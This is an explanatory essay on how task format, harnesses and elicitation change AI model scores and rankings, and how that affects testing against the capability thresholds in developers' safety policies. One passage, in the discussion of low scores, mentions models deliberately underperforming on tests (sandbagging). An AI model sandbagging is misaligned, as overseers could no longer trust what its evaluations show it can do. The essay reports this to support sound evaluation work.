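# When model rankings depend on task format: testing AI systems against capability thresholds

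## Task formats, model rankings and capability thresholds

An AI model's score on a test depends on what the model can do and on the test's format, which covers how the tester presents each task and how the model has to answer. A tester can pose the same problem in formal notation, in ordinary sentences or as a picture, and can ask for an open-ended answer or a choice from a list. These choices help some models more than others, so the model that ranks first in one format may rank lower in another.

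Task format can affect safety decisions as well as model rankings. Leading AI developers have published safety policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers test whether a model has reached such a threshold, often using scores from only one format. Anyone who runs or judges these tests needs to know how much the format affected the results.

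### One chess position in three formats

Chess is a convenient example because players already write positions down in several ways. In one endgame, White can give checkmate immediately by moving a rook from e1 to e8, at the far end of the board, where Black's own pawns trap the black king. The description of the position changes, but the question, "Which move gives checkmate?", and its answer stay the same.

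| Format | What the model receives along with the question |
|---|---|
| Symbolic | `6k1/5ppp/8/8/8/8/5PPP/4R1K1 w - - 0 1` |
| Textual | White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn. |
| Visual | A picture of a chessboard with these nine pieces on their squares, captioned "White to move" |

The symbolic version uses Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), the standard shorthand for chess positions. FEN lists the board row by row from the top, with capital letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares, so "6k1" means six empty squares, then the black king, then one empty square. The "w" means White moves next. The two dashes mean that neither castling nor en passant, special moves that depend on what happened earlier in the game, is available. The last two numbers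 are move counters.

These are matched versions of one task, meaning that they have the same correct answer and carry the same information relevant to it. The picture lacks the move counters, but they aren't needed to find the mate. A tester has to check for such differences position by position. If the white king stood on e1 with a rook on h1, for example, a FEN string would record whether White may still castle, but a picture would not. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this gap in *SEAM*, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that pairs FEN strings with board images, and say it affects very few of their questions. It cannot arise in the endgame above, where both kings have left their home squares and every pawn is still on its starting square, so neither castling nor en passant is possible.

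Natural-language versions of a task need the same care. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which gave models the same positions as FEN and as natural language, used a fixed template for the descriptions because free prose about chess is ambiguous and loses detail. For example, "White wins on the back row" is accurate for this endgame but too vague to serve as a version of the task. SEAM also includes equivalent formats from outside chess, pairing chemical strings with drawings of molecules and a plain-text music notation with sheet music.

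Testers choose how the model answers separately from how they present the position. They might list four moves and have the model pick one, or ask for the move outright. A free answer needs a notation. Human players write the mating move as Re8#, while chess programs write e1e8. *ChessQA* (2025), another chess benchmark, presents its positions in FEN and uses the programs' notation for moves because it gives each move exactly one spelling, so a computer can score answers by simple matching. Under a strict matching rule, a model that replied "Re8#" would score zero even though it had found the mate.

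Format therefore includes both how the task is presented and how the model answers it. A tester who compares a version that uses strings and four answer options with one that uses pictures and free answers cannot tell which of the two changes affected the score.

### Scores, rankings and rank reversals

Suppose a tester collects 100 positions like this one, prepares each as a string and as a picture, and gives both sets to two models with the same rules for answering. A model's score in a format is the percentage of positions it gets right, and a ranking lists the models in order of score. The figures in this example are invented.

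| | Strings | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 61 |
| Model B | 74 | 70 |

Model A leads Model B by 8 points on strings but trails it by 9 on pictures. This change in order between formats is a rank reversal. Both models do worse on pictures, but A loses 21 points and B only 4. If both had lost the same amount, A would still lead. Rank reversals also occur in real results, including among leading models of 2025 in the scores that Tang and colleagues published.

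In this case, which model is better at finding checkmates depends on the task format, unless there is a rule for combining the results from both formats.

### Performance and capability

A score records performance, meaning what the model did on one occasion under one set of conditions. Safety policies depend on capability, which testers have to infer from performance. Cognitive scientists have long made this distinction for people, whose performance can overstate or understate their capability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating, without knowing the material, and one who knows it but fails out of anxiety. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds a child who fails a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because she could not follow the wording of the question. It also describes a language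 model that cannot reply in the form such a test requires but may show the relevant understanding in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

There is no agreed definition of capability, but *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a useful one, under which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On that definition, Model A's 39 failures on pictures are hard to interpret. A may have had the right position and missed the mate, misread the picture and put a pawn on the wrong square, or found the mate and written it in the wrong notation. Its score would be 61 in each case.

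Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, put the problem into an equation. The traditional theory of testing treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, and the error averages out over enough questions. They argue that AI models break this assumption, because phrasing and settings push scores in a consistent direction. Their more realistic version, for a single question *i*, is

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

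Here φᵢ is the observed result and θᵢ the underlying ability on that question. The term s(xᵢ) is the shift due to how the question is presented, r(h) the shift due to settings such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing its words, and g(c) the shift due to the surrounding context, such as standing instructions. Only εᵢ is due to chance. Changing a question from a string to a picture affects s. Testing Model A on 10,000 pictures instead of 100 would reduce the chance error but not change s, so the tester would get a very precise estimate of how A does on pictures. Testers can instead vary the presentation and average the results, assuming that the shifts cancel. Jo and Wilson state that assumption explicitly, and point out that most benchmarks give each question only one wording, which leaves nothing to average.

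Some of the shift comes from the harness, the software and settings that present a test to a model and score its answers. In the chess example, the harness determines the size of the picture, the wording of the instructions, whether the model may try again after an illegal move, and whether "Re8#" counts. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own coding tool. This 9.5-point gap is well above the 2 to 4 points that, according to the same paper, studies present as a meaningful advance from one model to another.

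Another part depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. For the picture of the board, light elicitation might be an instruction to write out the position square by square before looking for a move, and heavier elicitation might be further training on thousands of board images. If either one lifted Model A from 61 to 80, the original 61 would have measured the tester's effort as much as the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation behind it is only a claim about a testing configuration. That seems right for low scores, but it is a little strong for high ones, since a model that reliably finds the mate without help has the capability being tested.

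A model may therefore score poorly because the test is weak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists more ways this can happen in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. A model may refuse a question that looks dangerous, underperform deliberately (which researchers call sandbagging), or lack a tool, such as internet access, that a real user would have. High scores can also mislead. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that multiple-choice questions let models reach correct answers by shortcuts. Even blind guessing among four listed chess moves scores about 25 out of 100.

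### What a capability threshold is for

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers can test for an ability before release, whereas evidence of harm would come only afterwards. Committing to a response early also makes it harder to weaken when a finished model is ready to sell. Bengio and colleagues describe such policies as typically a set of if-then commitments, in which the developer takes specified measures if a model reaches a given level.

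METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. The most frequently cited dangers were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Seven of the twelve policies also included a commitment to elicitation, so that tests would not understate what a model can do. The thresholds vary a good deal between companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

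Developers usually state a threshold in words, as something a model could do or help a person do in the world, but a test produces a number. Somebody has to choose the test, set a cut-off score and argue that a model scoring below it lacks the ability in question. The Frontier Model Forum calls the step from test results to judgements about real-world risk one of the most challenging parts of the work. Task format matters at this step because a cut-off that makes sense for strings may make no sense for pictures.

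### Why a reversal does not settle a threshold decision

A ranking compares models with each other, while a capability threshold is a fixed line that a model either reaches or doesn't, whatever the other models score. A rank reversal therefore does not necessarily mean that somebody misjudged a model against the threshold, as the invented scores show.

Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards for any model that finds at least 50 of the 100 checkmates. Both models meet that threshold in both formats, so the decision is the same even though the ranking reverses. If the threshold were 65, Model B would still need the safeguards in either format, but Model A would need them only if it were tested on strings, where it scores 82, and not on pictures, where it scores 61.

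In the opposite case, the format changes which side of the threshold models fall on but not their ranking. This gets less attention and is at least as worrying. A reviewer who looked only for ranking reversals would miss it. If the threshold stayed at 65 and Model B had scored 55 on pictures instead of 70, Model A would lead in both formats, but both models would be above the threshold on strings and below it on pictures.

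If the two formats put a model on different sides of the threshold, that alone doesn't show that either result is wrong. If the policy is about finding checkmates by any means, the 82 on strings is strong evidence that Model A can do it, since a user with a picture could type out the position. If the policy is about a robot that has to read a physical board through a camera, the 61 on pictures may be the fairer figure. But if the picture harness had been rejecting "Re8#", the 61 would be the result of a scoring error, and fixing it might remove the reversal.

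A reversal does bear directly on the decision in one common situation, when developers use the ranking itself as evidence that a new model is safe. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, a new model counts as safe if it scores consistently lower than an older one that the developer has already judged safe to release. Suppose that Model A is the new model and Model B the older one. On pictures, A scores 61 and B scores 70, so A would pass if the developer tested only pictures. On strings, A scores 82 and B scores 74, so A is not consistently weaker, and the developer has to test it against the threshold directly.

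## State what the threshold claims

A phrase like "could help make a biological weapon" is too vague to test a model against until someone decides whom the model would help, with what, and how much help would count. Published thresholds specify some of these details and leave the rest to the tester, so the tester must first write the threshold as a claim that a test could disprove.

In early December 2026, the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was 3.4, in effect since July, and that of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, was 3.1, from April. The text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting it after a model called Astra came close to a cyber threshold.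 OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met that threshold. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at each stage from research to release.

### The published wording

In these policies, "uplift" means the extra help a model gives an attacker, and "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

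| Policy | A biological threshold | A cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None |
| OpenAI | "High": a model gives people with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | "Critical": a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human guidance |
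| Google | "CBRN uplift level 1": a model gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", which adds to expected harm "at severe scale" | "Cyber uplift level 1": a model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add to expected harm on the same scale |

These thresholds describe abilities rather than scores. OpenAI's cyber threshold describes an ability of the model itself. Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological thresholds describe what a person and a model can do together, so testing the model alone measures only part of that ability.

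Google's thresholds turn on an outcome, additional expected harm, which is further from anything a tester can measure. In a simplified form,

extra expected harm = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × damage per success

Testing the model can inform the bracketed part of the formula. The number of attempts and the damage depend on how many people want to carry out an attack and how well society defends itself, and testers have to take those figures from threat experts. Two testers could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model has reached Google's threshold. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a capable model would encourage more attempts.

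The "chance without it" also differs between policies. Google compares the model with a world that has no generative AI, and OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic states no baseline for the threshold in the table. Suppose that 5% of novices would complete a task without AI, 20% with the best model of 2023 and 25% with the new model. The new model's uplift would be 20 percentage points compared with no AI, but 5 compared with the 2023 model. The choice of baseline could easily matter more than any effect of task format.

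Anthropic does give a baseline for its second biological threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon and is the most specific of its thresholds. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, there are perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to better track the threat it was worried about, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026).

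The table has an empty cell because Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. The policy has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, but the policy doesn't set a level of ability that triggers these safeguards. A reviewer therefore can't compare an Anthropic model's hacking scores with a threshold in the policy.

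Google's main thresholds, the "critical capability levels", concern severe harm. In April 2026 it added a lower set, the "tracked capability levels", for harm that is significant but not severe. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes separate assessments against the two CBRN levels. The same biology scores may therefore have to support two claims, and could be sufficient evidence for only one of them.

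### From harm to score line

Of the three frameworks, Google's explains most clearly how a threshold relates to a test. Google first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. It then defines the critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to lead to such harm. Google tests for those capabilities with "early warning evaluations" and looks more closely when a model reaches an "alert threshold" set slightly below the critical level.

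Here is how that might go for a biological threat, with invented details.

1. **Harm.** A small group releases a dangerous pathogen.
2. **Ability.** Groups like this usually fail because their laboratory work goes wrong and they can't tell why. The worrying ability is finding out why an experiment failed.
3. **Test.** The model gets 200 descriptions of failed, harmless experiments, each with four possible explanations, and has to choose the right one.
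4. **Score line.** Experts in the field average 60%, so the developer investigates further if the model scores 50% or more.

At the third step, someone explicitly chose a format of written descriptions with four options. Format also matters at the second step, though this is easier to miss. A person whose experiment has failed usually has a dish, a gel or a reading on a screen, and might well send the model a photograph. If so, reading photographs is part of the ability, and a test that uses only written descriptions doesn't measure it. At the fourth step, the 60% came from experts who answered these questions in this format, so it would no longer support a line at 50% if the developer switched to photographs.

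Google leaves a gap between an alert threshold and a critical level because a model may improve before the next assessment. The gap does not solve the format problem, since a format effect can be larger. In the chess example, Model A lost 21 points on pictures, which a margin of 10 points would not have covered.

Anthropic doesn't fix this chain in advance. Its policy states that the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic instead expects developers to make a strong argument for safety. It began moving in this direction in October 2024, when it replaced evaluations specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to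 approve each one.

Those are good reasons not to fix the test beforehand, but they don't apply to the claim. A developer can write down in advance who the user is, what the task is and which formats the user would meet, and still choose the questions later. Without that record, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer tested the model in the format that mattered or in one where it happened to do badly.

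Adding more numbers to the threshold may not make it much easier to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research already includes several. For example, a model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. But the company has revised this threshold twice in 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

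An outside review found that most policies also lack a quantitative risk tolerance, meaning a figure for how much risk the developer will accept. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, graded twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and the missing risk tolerance was among the most common gaps. Without that figure, a developer can set a score line by expert judgement but can't derive it from the harm.

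### Dangerous ability and acceptable release

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds of threshold, and the difference affects how to run a test. An enabling-capability threshold concerns what a model could help someone do without safeguards. An acceptable-deployment threshold concerns whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is low enough to release the model.

The Google, OpenAI and Anthropic policies all contain both an enabling-capability threshold and an acceptable-deployment threshold, under other names. Google assesses "inherent risk" before safeguards and "residual risk" after them. OpenAI's High level is an enabling-capability threshold, and its rule against deploying such a model until the risks "are sufficiently minimized" is an acceptable-deployment threshold. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety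 cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further, proposing structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Anthropic's policy lists the ability in one column of a table and the argument a developer should be able to make in another.

In a test of whether a model has a dangerous ability, a refusal is only a missing answer, but in a test of whether the model is fit for release, refusals are what the tester wants to measure.

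Format affects both a model's measured ability and its safeguards, but for different reasons. A model might fail to understand a photograph and so show less ability with pictures than with text. Or it might understand the photograph while its safeguards, built mainly for text, fail to detect a dangerous request. Pictures would then be the riskier format even if the model scored lower on them. A tester who reused the format with the best ability score to test safeguards would miss this risk.

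Some considerations affect whether a model should be released but not what it can do. Google, for example, may take into account whether a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, in which case its own release would add less risk. This is reasonable to weigh, but a report that gives only the final decision, "acceptable to release", could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the safeguards work or that similar models are already available. A capability test by itself can check only the first of these. Separating ability from the release decision is especially important in cyber, where the same skills serve attackers and defenders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), its first report on a single type of risk, covers which safeguards are sufficient, among other topics.

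### What the EU code and the policies require of tests

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a rule about format. It is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to state-of-the-art evaluations in the modalities (kinds of input or output, such as text, images or sound) relevant to the risk. If photographs are relevant to a biological risk, a signatory that tested only text would have to justify that choice.

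Under the code, signatories should also put at least as much effort into eliciting a model's abilities as realistic misusers would, and should match the conditions in which people will use the model, including its tools. Their evaluations should have internal validity, so that the result reflects the model and not a quirk of the test, and external validity, so that it holds outside the test. A large effect of task format on the results puts both kinds of validity in doubt.

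This is helpful but coarse. "Modalities" separates text from images, but not ordinary language from formal notation or free answers from multiple choice, since all of those are text. Deciding which modalities are relevant also requires a claim about the user and the task.

The companies' own policies are looser. Google promises to "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", meaning supporting software, computing power and other aids that people are likely to add to the model. It also accepts that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than Google puts into testing for it. Anthropic's current policy sets no standard for elicitation and mentions it only in the list of past changes. One of those changes, in 2024, replaced a rule that set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation with a general requirement to match the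 efforts of likely adversaries. That year Anthropic also disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. Neither Google's framework nor Anthropic's policy specifies how testers should present a question. The commitment to elicitation that METR found in many policies doesn't specify which formats to try either.

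A developer may also have more than one document in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the EU code and California's law on frontier AI. The framework says that the older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal limits for computing power. Anthropic also handles legal definitions in separate documents. A test report should therefore identify the document as well as the threshold, because a model that is below the threshold in one document may not have been shown to be below the threshold in another.

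### Rewriting a biological threshold

Anthropic's threshold for known types of weapon is a good one to practise on because it describes the user fairly well but leaves much of the rest open. The table shows what a tester might add to make the biological part a testable claim. The additions are illustrative, and biosecurity experts would need to choose them for a real test.

| Part of the claim | What Anthropic's wording supplies | What the tester adds |
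|---|---|---|
| User | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Teams of up to three, with no laboratory experience beyond their courses |
| Task | Making or obtaining a weapon, and using it | Harmless laboratory work that experts judge to be as hard as the steps where novices tend to fail |
| Help available | Nothing | The model without safeguards, web search, ordinary software, eight weeks |
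| Comparison | Nothing | Similar teams with the same time and tools but no AI |
| Amount of help | "Significantly" | At least twice as many teams finish |
| Formats | Nothing | Typed questions, photographs of equipment and results, and published papers with their figures; answers in free text |

Put together, the claim reads:

> Teams of up to three science graduates who have eight weeks, web search and ordinary software are at least twice as likely to complete the stand-in laboratory work if they can also use the model with its safeguards removed. They can type questions, send photographs and upload papers, and the model answers in free text.

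This claim could turn out to be false. If 30% of teams finish without the model and 33% finish with it, the model has not doubled their chances. Stating the claim in one sentence also makes its weak points easier to see and debate before the test. A rise from 1% to 2% counts as "twice as likely" but may be too small to matter or to detect with a realistic number of teams, so a reviewer might ask for a minimum rise in percentage points as well. A critic might also doubt that the harmless work is as hard as the dangerous kind.

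Few developers will run an eight-week trial for every model. Most will use a cheaper test, such as the 200 questions about failed experiments. The written claim is still useful because it shows what the cheaper test leaves out. The questions involve no human user, photographs or papers, and each supplies four possible answers that a real user would not have. A developer who uses them has to argue that a model scoring below 50% would not help the teams much.

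### Formats that matter to the harm

A simple way to sort formats is by whether they would exist outside a test. A person with a failed experiment would have a photograph of it, but not a list of four explanations guaranteed to include the right one.

The answer depends on the user, as Anthropic's two biological thresholds illustrate.

| Format | Science graduates, known weapon | Specialist team, new weapon |
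|---|---|---|
| Typed question in ordinary language | Matters to the harm | Matters to the harm |
| Photograph of equipment or results | Matters to the harm | Matters to the harm |
| Molecules written as chemical strings | Probably only in the test | Matters to the harm |
| List of answer options | Only in the test | Only in the test |
| Answer in one exact spelling | Only in the test | Only in the test, unless other software has to read it |

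Users can sometimes convert one format into another, which complicates the sorting. A chess player can type out a position from a picture, but a novice with a photograph of a failed experiment may not know which details to describe. If experts wrote the test's descriptions, they have already selected those details, so a high score could exaggerate the help a novice would get from typing. A low score wouldn't rule out help from photographs, since the model might detect something in a picture that the descriptions left out.

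OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold concerns a model that works without a person guiding each step, so the formats that matter are the ones the model's tools produce: source code, the text output of commands, records of network traffic and perhaps screenshots. A multiple-choice quiz on computer security would appear only in a test, as would a carefully written summary of a target system, unless the model can produce that summary itself.

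This sorting helps testers decide what to do with a surprising result. If a model falls below the threshold only because it wrote its answers in the wrong notation, the tester should fix the scoring and run the test again. If it falls below only on photographs, the low score may reflect a real limit on how much the model would help, and the tester should report it next to the text score. Formats that exist only in the test can still be useful, since multiple-choice questions are cheap and quick to mark, but a threshold decision should not depend on them.

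The list of formats also needs updating when the model changes. Google considers modality, among other characteristics, when deciding whether a new version of a model needs a fresh assessment. If an update lets a text-only model read photographs, a claim that includes photographs needs a new test, even if the model's text scores haven't changed.

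## Make versions of a task that differ only in presentation

After listing the formats that matter, a tester needs matched versions of the same problems in each format. Some published benchmarks have included faulty versions, and removing them can change the models' ranking.

There are three common ways to make a visual version of a text task. Here is what each would do to the rook endgame.

| Method | Visual version of the endgame | What stays the same | What changes |
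|---|---|---|---|
| Paired notations | A picture of the board replaces the FEN string | The position, the question and the answer | The whole notation: letters and digits become pieces on squares |
| Pictures of text | A screenshot of the FEN string | Every character | The model gets pixels instead of characters, in a particular font and size |
| Pictures in place of words | The written description, with a picture of a rook wherever the word "rook" stood | The rest of the sentence | A general word becomes one particular example |

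### Paired notations

Every task in SEAM pairs a written notation with a visual one. Tang and colleagues chose chess, chemistry, music and graphs (networks of points joined by lines) because people in each field already use both kinds of notation, and existing software converts one into the other. A graph, for example, can be written as a grid of 0s and 1s or drawn. Each field has four tasks of 200 questions, for a total of 3,200 questions. The chess tasks are to find a piece that attacks two others at once, pick out a legal move, solve a puzzle and judge which side is ahead. The chemistry tasks are to count carbon atoms, count hydrogen atoms, work out a molecule's weight and match a molecule to a description.

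Software draws the picture from the string, so nobody has to decide which details to include. The instructions and the four answer options are identical in both versions. The chessboards have coordinates along the edges and are shown from Black's side when Black is to move. Tang and colleagues also chose wrong options that were plausible but not too close to the right one, because a difference between formats can't show up if every model scores near 100% or is guessing.

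Two versions of a task can carry the same information and still require different work. The chemical strings in SEAM have a letter for every carbon atom, but a drawing usually shows carbon atoms only as corners and line ends. A model could count carbon atoms better in one version for that reason alone.

The drawing style seems to matter less. When Tang and colleagues changed the resolution of the chessboards, removed their colour or turned the molecules upside down, accuracy moved by at most 3.1 percentage points. They tried this only on Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, so it is weak evidence about other models.

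The bigger limitation is that few dangerous tasks have two standard notations. For example, no software can turn a photograph of a failed experiment into a sentence with exactly the same content.

### Pictures of text

Screenshots work for any text and keep every word. Tang and colleagues are only partly right to object that screenshots mainly test whether a model can recognise symbols.

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, turned 500 maths problems into images of black text on a white background. All four models in their main comparison did worse on the images, by 7.2 points on average. To separate reading from reasoning, they also had each model transcribe the images and then solve the problems from its own transcripts. One of the four, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 75.5% on the original text, 76.4% on its transcripts and 70.9% on the images, so it could evidently read the problems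 even though it solved fewer of them directly from the images. Newer models have the same weakness. Gemini-3.6-Flash, for example, fell from 82.0% on text to 77.8% on images when given graduate-level science questions.

Lau and colleagues also report that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers on images came with a correct transcription. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with transcripts, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly and would have got about a quarter of them wrong as plain text anyway.

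Other researchers have found the same pattern. van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, counted only questions that a model had transcribed perfectly. Even the most consistent of their 15 models, GPT-5-mini, gave the same answer to the text, image and mixed versions only 90.7% of the time. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), part of the gap remained after separate software extracted the text for the model.

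The choice of rendering can have a much larger effect. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found that changing the font alone could change accuracy by up to 47 points, with a handwriting font lowering it the most. Most models coped with images at half the original resolution but did much worse below that. On questions about scientific papers, most models did better with images of the real pages than with plain text. Results from a single artificial rendering may therefore be a poor guide to how models handle a user's documents.

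A screenshot can also change how much a model writes. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 618 characters per answer when it received text and 32 when it received images. Testers should ask for worked reasoning in both versions and record answer length, or they may compare a worked solution with a quick guess.

### Pictures in place of words

Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *TokenSwap*, replaced individual words with pictures in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. A model picked out words that a picture could represent, such as "cards" or "gas tank", and an image generator drew them. The researchers then used Gemini-2.0-Flash to filter the results in three ways:

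- The picture had to show what the word meant in that sentence.
- The replaced words had to matter. The model had to answer the original question correctly and get it wrong once the words were missing.
- The meaning had to be recoverable. The model wrote a caption for each picture, and had to answer correctly when the captions took the place of the original words.

This left 1,516 questions with 6,946 pictures. All 42 models that Hua and colleagues tested did worse with the pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 points.

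A picture can never match a word exactly, because "dog" means any dog and a picture shows a particular one. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this and aim for pictures whose meaning can be recovered. They showed 213 of the pictures to two people, who chose the intended word from four options 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. That is good for a single picture, but a question can contain several. If 8% of pictures are unclear and they are scattered evenly, about a third of the questions contain at least one. The real share may be lower, since the errors clustered in specialist subjects such as virology and the two people did not see the surrounding sentence. But the wrong options were fairly easy to rule out, which would have made the pictures look clearer than they were.

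Hua and colleagues ruled out other explanations more thoroughly. Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by no more than one point, so the extra input was not the problem. Replacing the words with images of the same words caused only a small drop for seven of the nine models tested. Most of the accuracy those seven lost came from replacing pictures of the words with pictures of the things they named.

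They also rebuilt the test with GPT-5-mini as the filter. The nine models they re-tested kept the same order, but the gaps changed. For example, Gemini-3-Flash's gap rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points. The choice of filter therefore affected the scores that a threshold decision would use more than it affected the ranking.

The size of a model's gap between text and pictures also depends on the method used to measure it. Hua and colleagues compared eight models that had taken both TokenSwap and SEAM. Models that scored well on one tended to score well on the other, but their gaps on the two tests were almost uncorrelated (-0.03). InternVL2.5-78B lost 3 points on SEAM and 32 on TokenSwap. Eight models is a small sample, but I see no basis here for treating "the visual gap" as a single property of a model. Testers should use the method whose inputs are closest to what a real user would send.

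### Checking reworded text

Two text versions of a task can also fail to match. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) took 103 theorems from a library of computer-checked mathematics. GPT-4o reworded each theorem in up to eight ways, and nine models had to judge whether each statement was true. Software, fixed templates and human reviewers were supposed to catch bad rewordings.

The table gives the average failure rates of four of the models on the first 50 theorems.

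| Kind of rewording | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Connective | "If and only if" becomes "exactly when" | 22.2% |
| Definition | "Prime" becomes "has exactly two positive divisors" | 8.7% |
| Comparison order | √x ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≤ √x | 8.3% |
| Equivalent statement | The same claim in another mathematical style | 7.3% |
| Synonym | One word replaces another | 5.3% |
| Active or passive | "n divides 0" becomes "0 is divisible by n" | 5.2% |
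| Quantifier | A different way of saying "for every" | 4.0% |
| Notation | n mod n becomes n % n | 4.0% |

The models seemed to have particular trouble with connectives, at least partly because many of the questions were wrong. Two people audited 15 connective rewordings and found that 7 (47%) had changed the meaning. One theorem, for example, states that a number that divides both *m* and *n* also divides their sum. GPT-4o reworded this to say that a number divides a sum "exactly when it divides each" part. That is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. Models that correctly answered "false" lost a mark. Without the faulty items, the failure rate for connectives was about 11%.

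To find such errors, Thomas and Thomas propose treating a rewording as suspect if at least six of nine models accept the original but fail the rewording. This check flagged all seven faulty connectives, and a run costs less than $10.

They then applied it to MathCheck, a published benchmark that pairs maths problems with AI-written rewordings, using four models and a cut-off of three. It flagged 4 of the 129 groups. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth, behind Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Judging by the percentages, GPT-4o had passed 122 groups, Haiku 121 and DeepSeek 120, so these three models were almost level before the removal. GPT-4o had given the expected answer in three of the four deleted groups, while Haiku and DeepSeek had given it in none.

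The check can't distinguish a wrong question from one that only the best model can answer. In one deleted group, one reworded question was so wordy that three models calculated how far someone had thrown an object instead of how far the throw had gone beyond a given range. That question might be confusing rather than wrong, in which case GPT-4o deserved credit for its answer.

The check also misses errors. Reading some of the MathCheck groups by hand turned up four more faulty rewordings, including one that changed "four times as old" to "four times more than". The check didn't flag them because the models had given the expected answers anyway. A person should read whatever the check flags before deleting it, and should also read a sample of what it passes.

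### Measuring how often rewording changes an answer

An obvious measure of consistency is the share of theorems that a model gets right in every wording. On the 50-theorem set, this ranged from 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82% for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o. But small differences in accuracy add up over several wordings. Haiku's accuracy was 86.0% and DeepSeek's 96.4%. If errors were independent, their chances of getting six wordings right would be

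0.860⁶ ≈ 40% and 0.964⁶ ≈ 80%

so most of the difference in consistency is just the difference in accuracy again.

Thomas and Thomas therefore propose the Conditional Inconsistency Rate, which counts only theorems that the model gets right in the original wording:

rate = theorems right originally but wrong in at least one valid rewording ÷ theorems right originally

Suppose a model gets 40 of 50 theorems right in the original wording. It gets every rewording right for 34 of those 40 and at least one wrong for the other 6. Its rate is 6 ÷ 40, or 15%. The 10 theorems it got wrong originally don't count, and a theorem with three failed rewordings counts once. The rate tends to rise as testers add rewordings, so a comparison between models is fair only if they are tested on the same set of rewordings.

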